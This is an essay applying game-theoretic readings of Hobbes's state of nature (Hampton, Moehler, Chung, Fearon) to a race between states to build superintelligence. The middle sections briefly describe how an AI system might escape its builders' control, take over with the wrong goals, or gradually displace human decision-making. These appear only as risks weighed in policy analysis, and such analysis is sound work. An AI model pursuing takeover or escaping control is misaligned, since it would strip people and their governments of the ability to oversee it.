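Suppose A and B both want a ruler. Each would most like to rule, but would rather obey the other than have no ruler. Once it is clear that one will not give way, the other gains nothing by holding out, so they only need a way to choose between them. A could promise to give way to B on a later occasion, or they could negotiate. A larger group could hold repeated ballots, with people voting for themselves at first and then switching to whichever candidate seems likely to win. After they have chosen a ruler, anyone who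 resists faces the ruler and everyone else together, so it is safer to submit.

The ruler also needs people to do the dangerous work of enforcing the law, and everybody would rather leave it to others. Hampton compares this to the philosopher David Hume's example of neighbours who would all benefit from draining a meadow. In Zenzinger's simplified version, there are three neighbours and the work takes two. If only one of the others has agreed to help, the third neighbour's choice decides whether the meadow is drained. He may therefore have good reason to help, which he would never have in a prisoner's dilemma.

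Zenzinger objects that all this takes foresight. A promise about a later occasion gives no reason to cooperate to someone who does not look ahead. In a negotiation he will hold out or lose interest, and in a ballot he has no reason to give up his first vote for a later result. The farsighted would have to set up the sovereign themselves and force the shortsighted to obey, which would take a lot of farsighted people. But Zenzinger argues that so many of them would soon recognise one another and cooperate, and would have much less need of a sovereign. Haji (1989), in *The "Inescapable" Prisoner's Dilemma*, goes further and argues that setting up a sovereign involves the same kind of dilemma as the war itself.

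Zenzinger tries to calculate what mix of shortsighted and farsighted people Hampton's account of war needs. A partner fails to cooperate if he is shortsighted or if he does not recognise that he is dealing with a farsighted person. Zenzinger adds the two probabilities together, although both can be true of the same partner, and so one of his probabilities comes to 1.4. With his payoffs of 3 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, and with farsighted people recognising each other half the time, his method implies that the farsighted stop cooperating once the shortsighted exceed 40% of the population. Without the double counting, the figure is 50%. The correction helps his argument, because the war would then require a shortsighted majority, which the farsighted would struggle to control.

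However, his comparison leaves out what happens to someone who cooperates and is attacked. The earlier calculation includes this. With S at −10 and d at 0.6, a population that is 95% farsighted can still be at war, and those 95% would be strong enough to control the rest. So the mixtures Hampton needs exist if misplaced trust is dangerous enough.

Zenzinger would reply that such a large majority could easily find one another. He suggests they could devise a test to expose anyone who cannot see beyond an immediate gain. Hampton accepts that a few people would form pockets of cooperation, but thinks the vast majority would not. Hobbes says in chapter 17 that small groups are not safe, because a slight advantage in numbers decides a fight between them. Members of a pocket would therefore still want a common power over themselves and their neighbours.

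That leaves the shortsighted, who never agree to anything. Zenzinger grants that even they would submit to a sovereign who already existed, because the threat would be immediate. Hobbes would have accepted this, since he thought a ruler who gained power by force had the same rights as one people had chosen. It is more of a problem for Hampton, because her explanation of how people escape war is most plausible if the farsighted make the agreement and impose it on everyone else.

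### Is this Hobbes's explanation?

A dangerous state of nature helps Hampton against Zenzinger, but it also exposes her to an objection from Piirimäe. Hampton says shortsighted people misread a low-risk repeated game, and one of her examples is an agreement between Alice and Bill to exchange a horse for a cow. But Hobbes cares most about an agreement closer to mutual disarmament, and a man who disarms first among enemies may be killed. Piirimäe quotes the Hobbes scholar Gabriella Slomp, who notes that Hampton admits nobody can safely play for the long term when the risks are high, yet does not accept that the state of nature is that risky. Piirimäe concludes that if it is, the shortsightedness account is "entirely unnecessary".

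The arithmetic partly supports him. The share q counts everyone who attacks, including conquerors and glory-seekers as well as the shortsighted. When trust is dangerous enough, a few attackers of any kind are enough to make fear reasonable. Still, some people have to be attackers, and the shortsighted are plausible candidates because, if *De Cive* is right, there are so many of them. They are also easier to govern, because prompt punishment gives them a reason to behave, while it may not deter someone who would rather die than accept an insult.

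Piirimäe also complains that Hampton repairs Hobbes's argument when she had set out to explain it. She says that Hobbes's account of conflict "fails us" and needs fixing, and that he "perhaps" meant to say something he did not say. She claims only that Hobbes may have been "confusedly trying" to present her own account. In her defence, a reader who wants one consistent argument from Hobbes has to add something, and Piirimäe himself adds numerical weights for superiority that are not in *Leviathan*. Piirimäe's criticism does count against treating the shortsightedness account as Hobbes's settled opinion, though the account could still explain how wars might start.

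Schaefer and Sohn argue that on Hampton's view violence breaks out only when foolish players are involved, and that Hobbes never says this. They are right that Hobbes stresses how reasonable it is to strike first when one cannot tell what the other person is like. But Hampton's account is consistent with that. Two farsighted people who have never met may attack each other because each thinks the other could be shortsighted, and neither would be a fool. Her account does require enough shortsighted people in the population to justify the suspicion, whereas Hobbes never makes the whole war depend on them.

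Their other objection is mathematical. In an endlessly repeated prisoner's dilemma between patient players, a huge range of behaviour can be stable, including lasting peace and permanent war, so the game can't show that war is inevitable, as Hobbes wanted to. Hampton's best reply is that this is why she adds shortsighted people to the game. Once there are too many of them, trusting a stranger is no longer worth the risk, which leaves only attacking of the two policies compared above. Below that level the objection stands, because a person does better to trust if everyone else trusts and to attack if everyone else attacks. Hampton has to assume that there are enough shortsighted people, and Hobbes gives no figure. She seems to accept part of this, since she says that her reading does not establish total conflict.

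### Why a ruler is still necessary

Hampton thinks that only a ruler could bring real peace to the state of nature, so she does not conclude that people can simply correct their mistake. In her view, the ruler would need enough power to make cooperation possible in the first place, because there would be almost no existing cooperation for a ruler with limited power to police.

Hampton does not think the ruler has to be absolute. In her seventh chapter, *The failure of Hobbes's social contract argument*, she remarks that few people finish *Leviathan* as convinced absolutists. *Hampton's justificatory strategy* (2012) traces the flaw she finds to Hobbes's psychology and ethics, which imply that nobody can give up the right of self-defence. But absolute sovereignty requires subjects to surrender everything to their ruler, including that right.

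A sovereign's penalty would also deter shortsighted people, provided that it follows the attack at once, because they respond to immediate consequences. A farsighted man who knows that his neighbours face the same penalty has less reason to fear them. Explaining the long-term benefits of cooperation to him would achieve nothing, since he already understands them and instead needs assurance that others won't attack him.

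Teaching by example requires a sacrifice. Suppose a farsighted player cooperates for one round with someone who is attacking him, hoping the other will learn from it and cooperate from then on. He loses 2 − S in that round. If the lesson works, he gains 1 in every later round, which is worth 1.5 today if d is 0.6 and 9 if d is 0.9. When S is 1, he loses only 1, so with d at 0.6 the lesson is worth trying if the chance of success is at least two in three. When S is −10, he loses 12, which is more than he could gain even with d at 0.9 and success certain. Hampton thought this sort of teaching was plausible only where little was at stake.

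Hobbes had hopes for teaching, but he expected the sovereign to do it, which requires a government that already keeps the peace. In chapter 30 of *Leviathan*, he says the sovereign has a duty to have the people taught why they should obey. Fear of punishment is not enough, he says, because people who do not understand the sovereign's rights will treat punishment as an act of hostility. He wants regular days set aside from work for this instruction. He also wants the universities to teach the right doctrine, since the preachers and gentlemen who influence everyone else learn their opinions there.

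Hobbes thought ordinary people would learn these lessons easily, because their minds were like "clean paper" unless the powerful or the learned had already written on them. He expected more trouble from the powerful and the learned, less because the subject was difficult than because it went against their interests. Powerful men resist any doctrine that sets up a power to restrain them, and learned men dislike anything that exposes their errors.

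## The view that AI racing is a mistake

Hampton's shortsighted man attacks his neighbour and ends up worse off by his own standards. Several writers on AI similarly argue that a state that races to build advanced AI acts against its own interest, even if it is likely to win.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept two assumptions that advocates of racing need and use them to argue against racing. One is that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage. The other is that states are rational, understand what the technology could do, and care above all about surviving. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also grant the advocates' four assumptions at first, but later question whether the winner could dominate everyone else and whether rivals are bound to race. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (October 2026), in *Superintelligence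 and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, warn the United States of three risks: a rival may overtake it, the race may cause a war, and humans may lose control of AI.

### A prize that rivals would fight to prevent

Katzke and Futerman argue that superintelligence would be worth racing for only if it brought a sudden leap in military power. If the improvement were gradual, other states could keep up or interfere. Superintelligence would also have to overcome nuclear deterrence, because a state does not dominate an enemy that can still destroy its cities.

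A nuclear-armed rival that understood this would see the project as a threat to its survival. It might use cyberattacks or conventional weapons against data centres and chip factories before the project was complete, hoping the war would stay limited. In a war game that Katzke and Futerman cite, the states that had fallen behind regularly went to war, though players in a game risk much less than governments.

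Katzke and Futerman consider three ways a state might race without running this risk, and find a problem with each. Its rivals might not realise what superintelligence could do, but then they wouldn't be racing and the state wouldn't need to beat them. The state might keep its progress secret, but the huge data centres and electricity supply it would need are hard to hide. Or its rivals might hold back because they expected to win, but this requires a close race, which leaves nobody time for safety. Better security could stop rivals from keeping pace by stealing the technology, but that would give them more reason to attack.

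Rendall and colleagues are less sure that a rival would attack. Officials may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine one nuclear power bombing another over what looks like harmless research. They think an attack would be more likely if the other side's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. They also describe how a race could lead to war even if neither side set out to stop the other's project. Nobody can count AI capabilities the way they count missiles, so both sides might expect to win a war. Automated weapons would leave leaders less time to think in a crisis. Most seriously, a state might fear that AI had made its nuclear forces easy to find and destroy, and so be quicker to use them.

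These dangers depend on what rivals believe, whether or not superintelligence would really let the winner dominate. A government that announces that the winner will rule the world therefore makes war more likely, even if it is wrong. Disbelief makes a preventive attack unlikely, but as Rendall and colleagues point out, officials who think superintelligence is science fiction will also ignore the danger of losing control of it.

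### Less time to learn to control it

Katzke and Futerman argue that the chance of losing control of a superintelligent system must be higher if the racers are right about its military advantage, though they do not estimate that chance. A system that could defeat every foreign army could also defeat the army of the state that built it. To have this advantage over other advanced AI systems too, it would probably have to improve extremely fast, leaving little time to work out how to control it.

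Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing would leave less safety work done by the time AI reaches any given level of capability. This is their reply to the racers' claim that slowing AI down would also slow alignment research. Suppose that racing doubles the speed of development, so that a new generation of AI arrives every six months instead of every twelve. Researchers could still study each generation, but they would have only half as long to learn from it before the next one replaced it. The argument assumes that the number of researchers stays the same. A racing state could hire more, but it would be under pressure to put them to work on capability.

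Much safety research also consists of tests that show when a system has become too dangerous to develop or use. These tests are of little value to a developer who would lose too much by stopping.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe five kinds of catastrophe, and even complete success in alignment would remove only one of them, a takeover by AI systems with the wrong goals. The people who control an obedient system could still misuse it, and a rival could still start a war to stop it from being built. A series of disruptions could wear down a society until it collapsed. Or people could hand over one decision after another to AI, each time for a good competitive reason, until they no longer controlled much. Preventing these outcomes takes legislation, treaties and public debate, which do not necessarily speed up when AI development does.

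Leopold Aschenbrenner argued the opposite, that a race could make AI safer, because a country with a healthy lead could "cash in" part of it by slowing down at the dangerous stage. Rendall and colleagues object that the United States would first have to get that far ahead without provoking an attack, and then persuade or force China to accept its safety rules. They add that the United States would have to want those rules itself, and they see little sign that the Trump administration cares whether superintelligence is aligned.

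### What the winner would get

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that getting to AGI first would allow a state to dominate the others. Dominance may depend on the size of the gap between rivals' AI systems. An AI at level 30 might dominate rivals stuck at level 15 but not a rival at level 29. Advocates of racing seem instead to imagine a level of capability at which AI defeats anything weaker.

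Rivals can also keep the gap small by sabotaging the leader, training their own models on the outputs of the leader's model, or stealing that model. Only the highest of five recognised security levels would keep out the most capable states, and in 2025 Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reported that AI companies were generally thought to be at level 2 or 3. Very rapid AI self-improvement might still open up a large gap, but it would also make it more likely that nobody could control the resulting system, in which case no state would have won.

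Katzke and Futerman assume that the winner would dominate, and ask who within the winning state would hold the power. American advocates usually want their country to win in order to protect democracy. But the few people in control of a system that could defeat any foreign army would also have a decisive advantage over their fellow citizens. They could carry out a coup much more easily, and the public would have little chance to restrain them if the project were built quickly and in secret. This objection has force for anyone who values democracy, but a dictator might see the concentration of power as a benefit if he was sure he would keep control of the project.

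A racer may also overestimate its chance of winning. The first of the three risks Rendall and colleagues list is that at most one side can win, and it might not be the United States. A country that is ahead could lose its lead by provoking a race with a rival that was not trying to overtake it.

Some of these arguments weaken each other. If AGI wouldn't bring domination, rivals have less reason to start a war over it. Katzke and Futerman reply that if superintelligence brings domination, racing for it is extremely dangerous, and if it doesn't, there is nothing to race for. This is a good reply to someone who is certain whether the winner will dominate. But a government might think there is a one in five chance of that. For that government, both the prize and the dangers are smaller, and the argument doesn't show which is larger.

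### The steps that carry the weight

A risk may be worth taking, so Katzke and Futerman have to show that a state would prefer mutual restraint to racing alone and winning. They claim that any "non-negligible" chance of war, loss of control or upheaval at home is enough to give both the United States and China this preference.

Katzke and Futerman's argument depends mainly on their assumption that states care above all about survival. If the rival is holding back, a state that wants only to survive is already safe. It would gain nothing by winning, so even a small danger would be reason enough to hold back too. A state that wants to dominate others, like Hobbes's conquerors, or that wants the wealth AGI might bring, does gain by winning, and will hold back only if the danger outweighs the gain. Katzke and Futerman say that advocates of racing want security, not expansion. They also quote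 Dario Amodei of Anthropic calling on democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority", which could be a means of survival or serve a more ambitious goal.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum make their case by revising the racers' prisoner's dilemma in three steps. Each row below gives the payoffs to one side:

| | Both hold back | Races alone | Both race | Holds back alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
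| The racers' view | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| After counting the dangers | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| After doubting the prize | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| After adding cooperation | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The second row is still a prisoner's dilemma. In the third row, if a state's rival holds back, the state gets 3 whether or not it races. If the rival races, the state gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is never worse and sometimes better, so any doubt about the rival makes it the sensible choice. The game becomes an assurance game only in the last row, because mutual restraint is worth 5 there.

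The case therefore depends heavily on the last revision. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum base it on what states could achieve if they restrained themselves together. States could agree on safety standards, check each other's compliance and punish violations. Deterrence might help too, with each side threatening to sabotage any project that got too close to superintelligence, though Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum worry that this could itself lead to war. If none of this is possible, the third row applies.

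They count the dangers of haste only when both sides race, although a lone racer could also lose control of its AI. If they had lowered the payoff for racing alone to 2 for this reason, they would have reached the same result, because the third row would already have been an assurance game. They say that only the order of the numbers matters, but a small change in this number alters the order.

### Five kinds of error

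None of the three papers mentions Hampton, so the comparison with her account is an inference. They attribute at least five kinds of error to racers, and only two of them resemble the shortsightedness she described:

| Error | What the racer gets wrong | Hampton's kind |
|---|---|---|
| Underrating the danger | How likely or how bad a catastrophe would be | Neither |
| Overrating the prize | What winning would bring, or the chance of winning | Neither |
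| Misreading rivals | Whether they are racing, or would race in any case | Neither |
| Treating a repeated contest as a single one | Whether the parties will still need each other after one of them builds AGI | Cognitive |
| Discounting later losses | How much weight to give to harm that is further off | Affective |

The first and last of these are easy to confuse. Rendall and colleagues say that people commonly dismiss the dangers of AI as too improbable or too far in the future. Their example is the political scientist James Fearon, who asks how anyone can usefully define a superintelligence that nobody can currently conceive of. They reply that something can be hard to conceive of and still be likely, as viruses were before modern medicine. Someone who thinks a catastrophe improbable has a belief that evidence could change. An official who accepts that a catastrophe is likely, but cares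 only about what happens before the next election, has no false belief for this reply to correct, and he is the one who resembles Hampton's affectively shortsighted man.

Even then, the resemblance is partial. In Hampton's account, people undervalue years of profitable dealings with the same partner. In the AI papers, they more often undervalue avoiding a disaster, which might happen without the rival doing anything. The two accounts match when the later loss is a loss of cooperation, for example if a country wins a short lead and then finds that its rival will no longer share information about dangerous systems.

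The case for calling the race a repeated contest comes mainly from Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who point out that the first AGI might be safe and a later one not. Misuse might also be prevented for years and then happen. If so, the winner will still need other countries to be careful. A government that expects the contest to end when it reaches AGI would be right if AGI did end it, but otherwise it makes the same sort of mistake as a farmer who doesn't notice that he will need his neighbour again next year.

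Rendall and colleagues think American fears about China's aims go beyond the evidence. If they are right, a patient and careful government could race out of unjustified fear. This doesn't fit Hampton's account, in which farsighted people are right to fear their partners. Rendall and colleagues also suspect that some people who promote the idea of a race know better, since much of the lobbying comes from technology companies with an interest in avoiding regulation. If a company profits from exaggerating the threat, only the officials who believe it are making a mistake.

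The three papers mostly allege mistakes about the danger, the prize and the rivals, and contain much less about impatience. A government could value future cooperation correctly and still race because it had misjudged the chance of losing control. AI racing could therefore be a mistake even if Hampton's explanation does not fit it.

### When the rival is already racing

A critic can reply to all these arguments that in a prisoner's dilemma, too, both sides do worse when both fight than when neither does, yet neither is making a mistake. Even if mutual racing is bad for both sides, it doesn't follow that either should stop while the other continues.

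In Piirimäe's analysis, a player in a prisoner's dilemma must prefer attacking a peaceful neighbour to living in peace with him, and must prefer fighting an aggressor to giving in. The AI papers dispute only the first preference. In every row of the table above, a state whose rival is racing gets more by racing than by holding back. The same is true of the payoffs in *The Manhattan Trap*, where mutual restraint is worth 10 to each side, racing alone 2, mutual racing 1 and holding back alone 0.

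Katzke and Futerman even give an example in which racing is rational. Suppose the United States is about to build superintelligence and thinks there is a 10% chance of losing control of it. It also thinks that if it stops, there is a 20% chance that China will build one, which it considers just as disastrous whatever the result. A state that cares only about survival will choose the 10% risk. However, the example leaves out war. If going ahead also added a 15-percentage-point risk of an equally bad war, the total risk would be 25%, and stopping would be safer. Stopping would also be safer if it reduced the chance of China building one from 20% to 5%.

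Katzke and Futerman's general answer is that a state rarely knows what its rival will do and has to act on a probability. With their payoffs, holding back is the better choice if the chance that the rival will do the same is above one in nine. Even imperfect inspections could provide that much confidence, and they think large data centres would be fairly easy to observe. But the threshold is low because they value mutual restraint highly, and it rises to one in three with the final payoffs in the table.

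Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think no state is ever certain that its opponent will race no matter what, and they take no position on whether a state with that certainty should race. A state that races gives its rival a reason to race too, and may give it the false impression that mutual restraint is impossible. Holding back makes the rival less likely to race, and the state can still use diplomacy or deterrence.

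This is probably the most important step in their argument, because it could justify restraint even in a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose that if a state races, there is a 90% chance its rival will too. With the racers' own payoffs, racing is worth 2.2 on average (a tenth of 4 plus nine tenths of 2). Holding back is worth more if it brings the rival's chance of racing below about 27%. With the final payoffs, it only has to bring the chance below 76%. But the rival must be able to see the restraint and must respond before gaining too much. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give reasons to expect some response but don't estimate its size.

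A state that holds back may be left permanently worse off if its rival doesn't reciprocate. Zenzinger makes a similar point about Hampton, who relied on the political scientist Robert Axelrod's finding that cooperative strategies often do well in repeated games. Zenzinger imagines three players who always defect and a fourth who begins by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move. The fourth player loses the first round against each of the others and never makes up the loss.

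Some precautions make sense even if a rival is determined to race. Rendall and colleagues recommend sharing safety research, since no country benefits if its rival loses control of a superintelligent system. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. A country that shares alignment methods in the same way gives up little and makes its rival's AI less dangerous to everyone.

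Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also mention a more radical answer in a footnote, though they do not rely on it. Human extinction might be much worse than domination by a rival. If so, and if a second racer made extinction sufficiently more likely, it would be better to hold back even while the other side raced. Katzke and Futerman quote the physicist Arthur Compton, who took this view of the risk that the first atomic test would burn up the atmosphere. "Better to accept the slavery of the Nazis," he said, than to risk ending humanity. The Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red", which Rendall and colleagues quote from other writers on AI strategy, expresses the opposite preference.

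Without Compton's ranking, the three papers support a narrower conclusion than they sometimes state. A state that starts a race with a rival who would have held back has made a mistake, at least judged by the final payoffs, but the rival doesn't make a mistake by joining in when it sees no way to make the first state stop.

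## The view that distrust is enough, without any mistake

A state may have no better option than to join a race its rival has started. But it may also race against a rival that would have held back, because it cannot tell what the rival will do. Some readers of Hobbes think the war he describes begins in the same way, with people who prefer peace and reason well fighting because they do not know what kind of people they are facing.

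### How sure a peaceful person has to be

In *Why Hobbes' State of Nature is Best Modeled by an Assurance Game*, Moehler (2009) bases this reading on Hobbes's second law of nature, to disarm if others do, and his third, to keep agreements. As Schaefer and Sohn explain, Moehler thinks these laws solve different problems. In the state of nature, people are willing to disarm but need assurance that others will too. Cheating becomes a problem only after they form a society, when the sovereign deals with it by punishing the Foole every time.

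Moehler agrees with Hampton that some people attack because they misjudge their situation. But he thinks everyone who understands it is in an assurance game, where each side likes mutual peace best. These people fail to cooperate only because they can't be sure of each other.

Eggers also thinks that the war in *Leviathan* doesn't depend on irrational behaviour. Even the equal hope that sets people against each other is a realistic judgement of their equal abilities, not vanity. But he argues that the assurance game leaves out the source of people's distrust. Sometimes two people need the same thing and cannot share it, so mutual cooperation is impossible, and their fights give everyone else a reason to be afraid.

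How sure a peaceful man, A, has to be that B will cooperate depends on the payoffs. Let p be the chance that B cooperates. With the payoffs of the earlier assurance game, A expects 4p + 1(1 − p) from cooperating and 3p + 2(1 − p) from defecting. Cooperating is at least as good for A if p ≥ 1 − p, which means p must be at least 1/2.

If lone cooperation pays −10 instead of 1, A should cooperate only if

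4p − 10(1 − p) ≥ 3p + 2(1 − p),

which means that p must be at least 12/13, or about 92%. A man who is 90% sure that his neighbour is peaceful should then attack him, although he would much rather live in peace with him. Moehler's own payoffs are milder (−2 for lone cooperation and 0 for mutual defection) and give a threshold of 2/3.

### Peace is stable too

In the assurance game, peace is as stable as war, which weakens it as an explanation of war. Schaefer and Sohn conclude that the game gives no reason to think war inevitable. They add that it assumes people choose simultaneously, without knowing each other's choice. Real people can talk first, or one can act and let the other respond. In experiments they cite, players who could communicate were overwhelmingly likely to reach the better outcome.

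It is less clear that talking would work in the state of nature. A man who has decided to attack gets 3 if his neighbour is peaceful and 2 if the neighbour attacks as well. He therefore wants the neighbour to be peaceful and will promise peace even though he plans to attack. This means that a promise of peace proves little. Players in a laboratory may trust such a promise anyway, because their lives aren't at risk.

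When players of the assurance game can't communicate, theory does not determine which outcome they will reach. Some computer models of a population playing it end in universal defection, while others often end in universal cooperation. So the game shows how peace-loving people could come to fight, but predicting that they will requires a further assumption.

### Not knowing who is dangerous

Chung (2015), in *Hobbes's State of Nature*, adds uncertainty about what other people are like. His model is Bayesian, which means that players assign probabilities to what they cannot observe and revise them in the light of evidence. Modest people would rather live in peace with a peaceful neighbour, while aggressive people would rather attack him, and nobody can see which type a stranger is. Chung shows that universal war can break out even when most people are modest, and that a major reason is the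 value people place on their own lives.

According to Schaefer and Sohn, war is the only possible outcome of Chung's model in two cases: when a substantial share of the population is aggressive, or when people put an almost unlimited value on staying alive. Valuing life more matters because it raises the assurance threshold. If cooperating alone has a payoff of −100, a peaceful man has to be just over 99% sure that his neighbour will cooperate, so one attacker in a hundred is enough to start a general war.

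Schaefer and Sohn reply that Hobbes did not treat life as infinitely valuable, since he wrote that great suffering can lead men to count death among the goods. Chung's argument therefore works only if a real share of people, even a small one, are aggressive. Yet Hobbes derives the war from competition and distrust before he mentions anyone who enjoys conquest.

### How trust unravels

Schaefer and Sohn try to explain the war without assuming any conquerors. In their model, two strangers get $2 each if both cooperate and $1 each if both defect. If only one defects, he gets $3 and the other gets nothing. The dollars stand for anything people might fight over. Someone who cared only about his own money would be in a prisoner's dilemma.

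But most people in the model also dislike unequal outcomes, whichever side they are on. The number α, which Schaefer and Sohn call modesty, measures how much. A person with an α of zero or more values an outcome at

own money − α × the gap between the two amounts.

Mutual cooperation is worth 2 to him, because there is no gap between the players' payoffs. Exploiting a cooperator is worth 3 − 3α, being exploited is worth −3α, and mutual defection is worth 1. If α is below 1/3, he would rather exploit a cooperator than cooperate with him, so he always defects. Only conquerors, whose α is below zero, enjoy being ahead. Other players with an α below 1/3 may dislike it, but not enough to give up the extra dollar.

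Everyone else will cooperate if the chance that the other person cooperates is high enough. The threshold is (1 + 3α)/(6α):

| Modesty (α) | Chance of cooperation needed |
|---|---|
| 1/3 | 100% |
| 1/2 | 83% |
| 1 | 67% |

Suppose that people's values of α are spread evenly between 0.2 and 1, and that everyone knows this but can't see a particular stranger's α. One person in six has an α below 1/3 and will always defect, so the chance that a stranger cooperates is at most 83%. That is too low for anyone with an α below 1/2, so they defect too. Defectors then make up 37.5% of the population, which leaves at most 62.5% to cooperate. Even the most trusting people, whose α is 1, need 67%, so nobody cooperates.

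People can reason their way through all this without having met a defector. It requires only common knowledge of rationality. Schaefer and Sohn compare the process to the economist George Akerlof's model of a used-car market, in which a few bad cars that buyers can't identify lower the average quality of the cars on sale and can make the market collapse. They also discuss a computer simulation by the philosopher Peter Vanderschraaf, in which players learn from experience instead of working everything out in advance. There too, a tiny share of aggressive players pushes the rest towards war.

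Uncertainty causes most of the conflict. If people could see each other's α, any two with values of at least 1/3 could live in peace. In the example, such pairs make up 69% of meetings (5/6 × 5/6). When people can't see each other's α, none of these pairs cooperate, although no one has miscalculated.

However, the result depends on how modesty is distributed. If α ranges from 0.2 to 2 instead of from 0.2 to 1, only 7% of people always defect. Some of the more cautious people then defect too, but the process stops with 83% still cooperating. Schaefer and Sohn acknowledge that cooperation can survive in a population that is altruistic enough. They consider it a weak assumption that Hobbes's people are not that altruistic. Given what Hobbes says about human nature, they may be right, but the assumption is about numbers he never gave.

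In the model, distrust still starts with a few dangerous people who would exploit a peaceful neighbour. Unlike the people who start the trouble in Hampton's account, they needn't be shortsighted.

### When rivals want to be ahead

Piirimäe gives relative standing the opposite effect. The people in Schaefer and Sohn's model mostly dislike a gap, and this is what makes cooperation possible. Piirimäe's glory-seekers want a gap in their favour. When the gap gets half the weight, the assurance game becomes this prisoner's dilemma:

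| With half the weight on the lead | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 2, 2 | −0.5, 2.5 |
| A defects | 2.5, −0.5 | 1, 1 |

Proof that B is peaceful would no longer help. In general, the game changes in this way when the weight on the lead is greater than

(mutual cooperation − lone defection) / (mutual cooperation − lone cooperation).

With the original payoffs, the critical weight is (4 − 3)/(4 − 1), or 1/3. Piirimäe thinks Hobbes's argument fits a different set better, with payoffs of 3.5 for lone defection and 0.5 for lone cooperation, which lowers the critical weight to 1/7. If the payoffs are 3 for lone defection and −10 for lone cooperation, it is 1/14, since an attack that does the victim great harm also puts the attacker far ahead. So when misplaced trust is more dangerous, peaceful people need more assurance, and it takes less pride to make someone prefer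 attack.

War can start even if not everyone is proud. With Piirimäe's second set of payoffs, a man who cares nothing for being ahead should still attack if he sees more than a 25% chance that his neighbour is a Foole. Piirimäe argues that being attacked while disarmed is so harmful that even a small chance of it should be enough reason to attack.

A government that cares enough about leading in AI would likewise treat good evidence that its rival had slowed down as a chance to extend its lead.

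### Why rivals cannot just tell each other

Two sides that both want peace have good reason to say so, and it is unclear why that wouldn't be enough to keep the peace. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) raises a similar puzzle about states in general. War is costly, so there should be some settlement that both sides would prefer to fighting.

Suppose that A and B both claim land worth 100, that A has an 80% chance of winning all of it in a war, and that the war would cost each side 10. A expects 70 from fighting and B expects 10, so any division that gives A between 70 and 90 is better for both than war. Fearon argues that the usual explanations of war, such as the lack of a government above states, don't show what prevents the two sides from agreeing on such a division. He also doubts that some things can't be divided, because states can usually make up the difference with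 payments or concessions elsewhere. He finds two other explanations more convincing.

One is that states have private information about their strength and resolve, and reasons to misrepresent it. B might have a secret weapon that would make the war an even match, in which case it expects 40 from fighting instead of 10. B could tell A this, but a weak B would say the same to get a better deal. It could show A the weapon, but then A could prepare for it. If A thinks there is a 90% chance that B is weak, it does best to offer B 11. A weak B will accept this and a strong one will fight, so A gets about 84 on average. Offering 41, which even a strong B would accept, leaves A with 59. So A knowingly accepts a 10% risk of war, and clearer thinking would not change its decision.

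The other answer is that a state may be unable to bind itself to a promise. Suppose there are no secrets, and everyone knows that A will be unbeatable next year. B would stay at peace if it could trust A to leave it 15. But next year A could take everything, and nobody could make it keep its word, so B does better to fight now for an expected 10. In Fearon's view, a rational state might start a preventive war because its rival can't make a binding promise, rather than because of the shift in power as such.

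*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies both answers to states competing to build superintelligence. It attributes a significant risk of pre-emptive war to both, especially to the difficulty of making binding promises.

### Showing that one has slowed down

AI developers that would like to slow down face the same two problems. A company knows how much of its computing power goes into training and how good its unreleased models are, while its rivals mainly see what it releases. The company could delay a release and keep training in private. It also has reasons to mislead, since it wants to look advanced to investors and may want to look cautious to regulators and rivals. An announcement that it has slowed down is therefore weak evidence, even if true. Letting a rival's engineers inspect the company would provide much better evidence, but could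 reveal the methods it is trying to protect.

Even a rival that believes the announcement has to consider whether the pause will last. A company that pauses still has its staff, its chips and its partly trained models, so it can restart quickly. It may be most tempted to do so once its rival has paused as well, because a short burst of work could then put it ahead. If one company is American and the other Chinese, they also have no common government to hold them to a pause.

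### False beliefs and faulty reasoning

A belief can be reasonable on the evidence and still be false. Suppose an official sees a foreign company buying huge numbers of chips, hiring researchers and refusing inspections, and concludes that it is racing. If the company bought the chips to serve its customers, his conclusion is false but still reasonable. Another official who ignores every sign of restraint because he made up his mind years ago is reasoning badly, even if the company turns out to be racing.

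Fearon similarly distinguishes leaders whose biases make them neglect the costs of war from rational leaders who miscalculate because they lack information. The shortsighted people in Hampton's account belong in the first group, but her farsighted players, who rightly fear strangers, do not. If distrust alone explains a race, everyone in it could be like these farsighted players.

Suppose two developers would each slow down if they were sure the other would, but each sees only an 80% chance of that. If slowing down alone is worth −10, each needs that chance to be 92% before it will slow down, so both race. Each may then wrongly conclude that the other never wanted to slow down, because seeing it race seems to support that conclusion.

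Since both developers already prefer restraint, they need a way to verify each other's restraint. Suppose they agree to slow down and submit to inspections, and each is 80% sure that the other is keeping its word. Suppose also that an inspection never accuses an honest developer and catches a cheat three times out of four. Of a hundred such rivals, 80 would be honest and pass, and 5 of the 20 cheats would also pass. A rival that passes therefore has an 80/85, or 94%, chance of being honest, which is just enough to keep both developers from racing. If inspections caught only half the cheats, the figure would be 89%, and both would go back to racing. Even the better inspections would have to continue for as long as the agreement did, since a developer could start cheating after it passed.

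## Would an accurate estimate of the danger stop the race?

Inspections can reassure a developer that already wants to slow down if its rival does, but they don't help with one that thinks the danger is small and would keep racing even if its rival stopped. If that developer is wrong about the danger, a better estimate might change what it wants, depending on what it stands to gain and lose.

### A model of racing and pausing

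In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) calculate how bad a catastrophe has to be before a self-interested state would rather pause than race. In their model, two states compete to build superintelligence, and each chooses once between racing and pausing. A state that wins safely gets 1. A state that loses to a rival whose AI stays under control gets 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage and ranges from 0, where losing is as good as winning, to 1, where the loser gets nothing. If the winner loses control of its AI, both states get −C. C can be greater than 1, since extinction might be much worse than victory is good.

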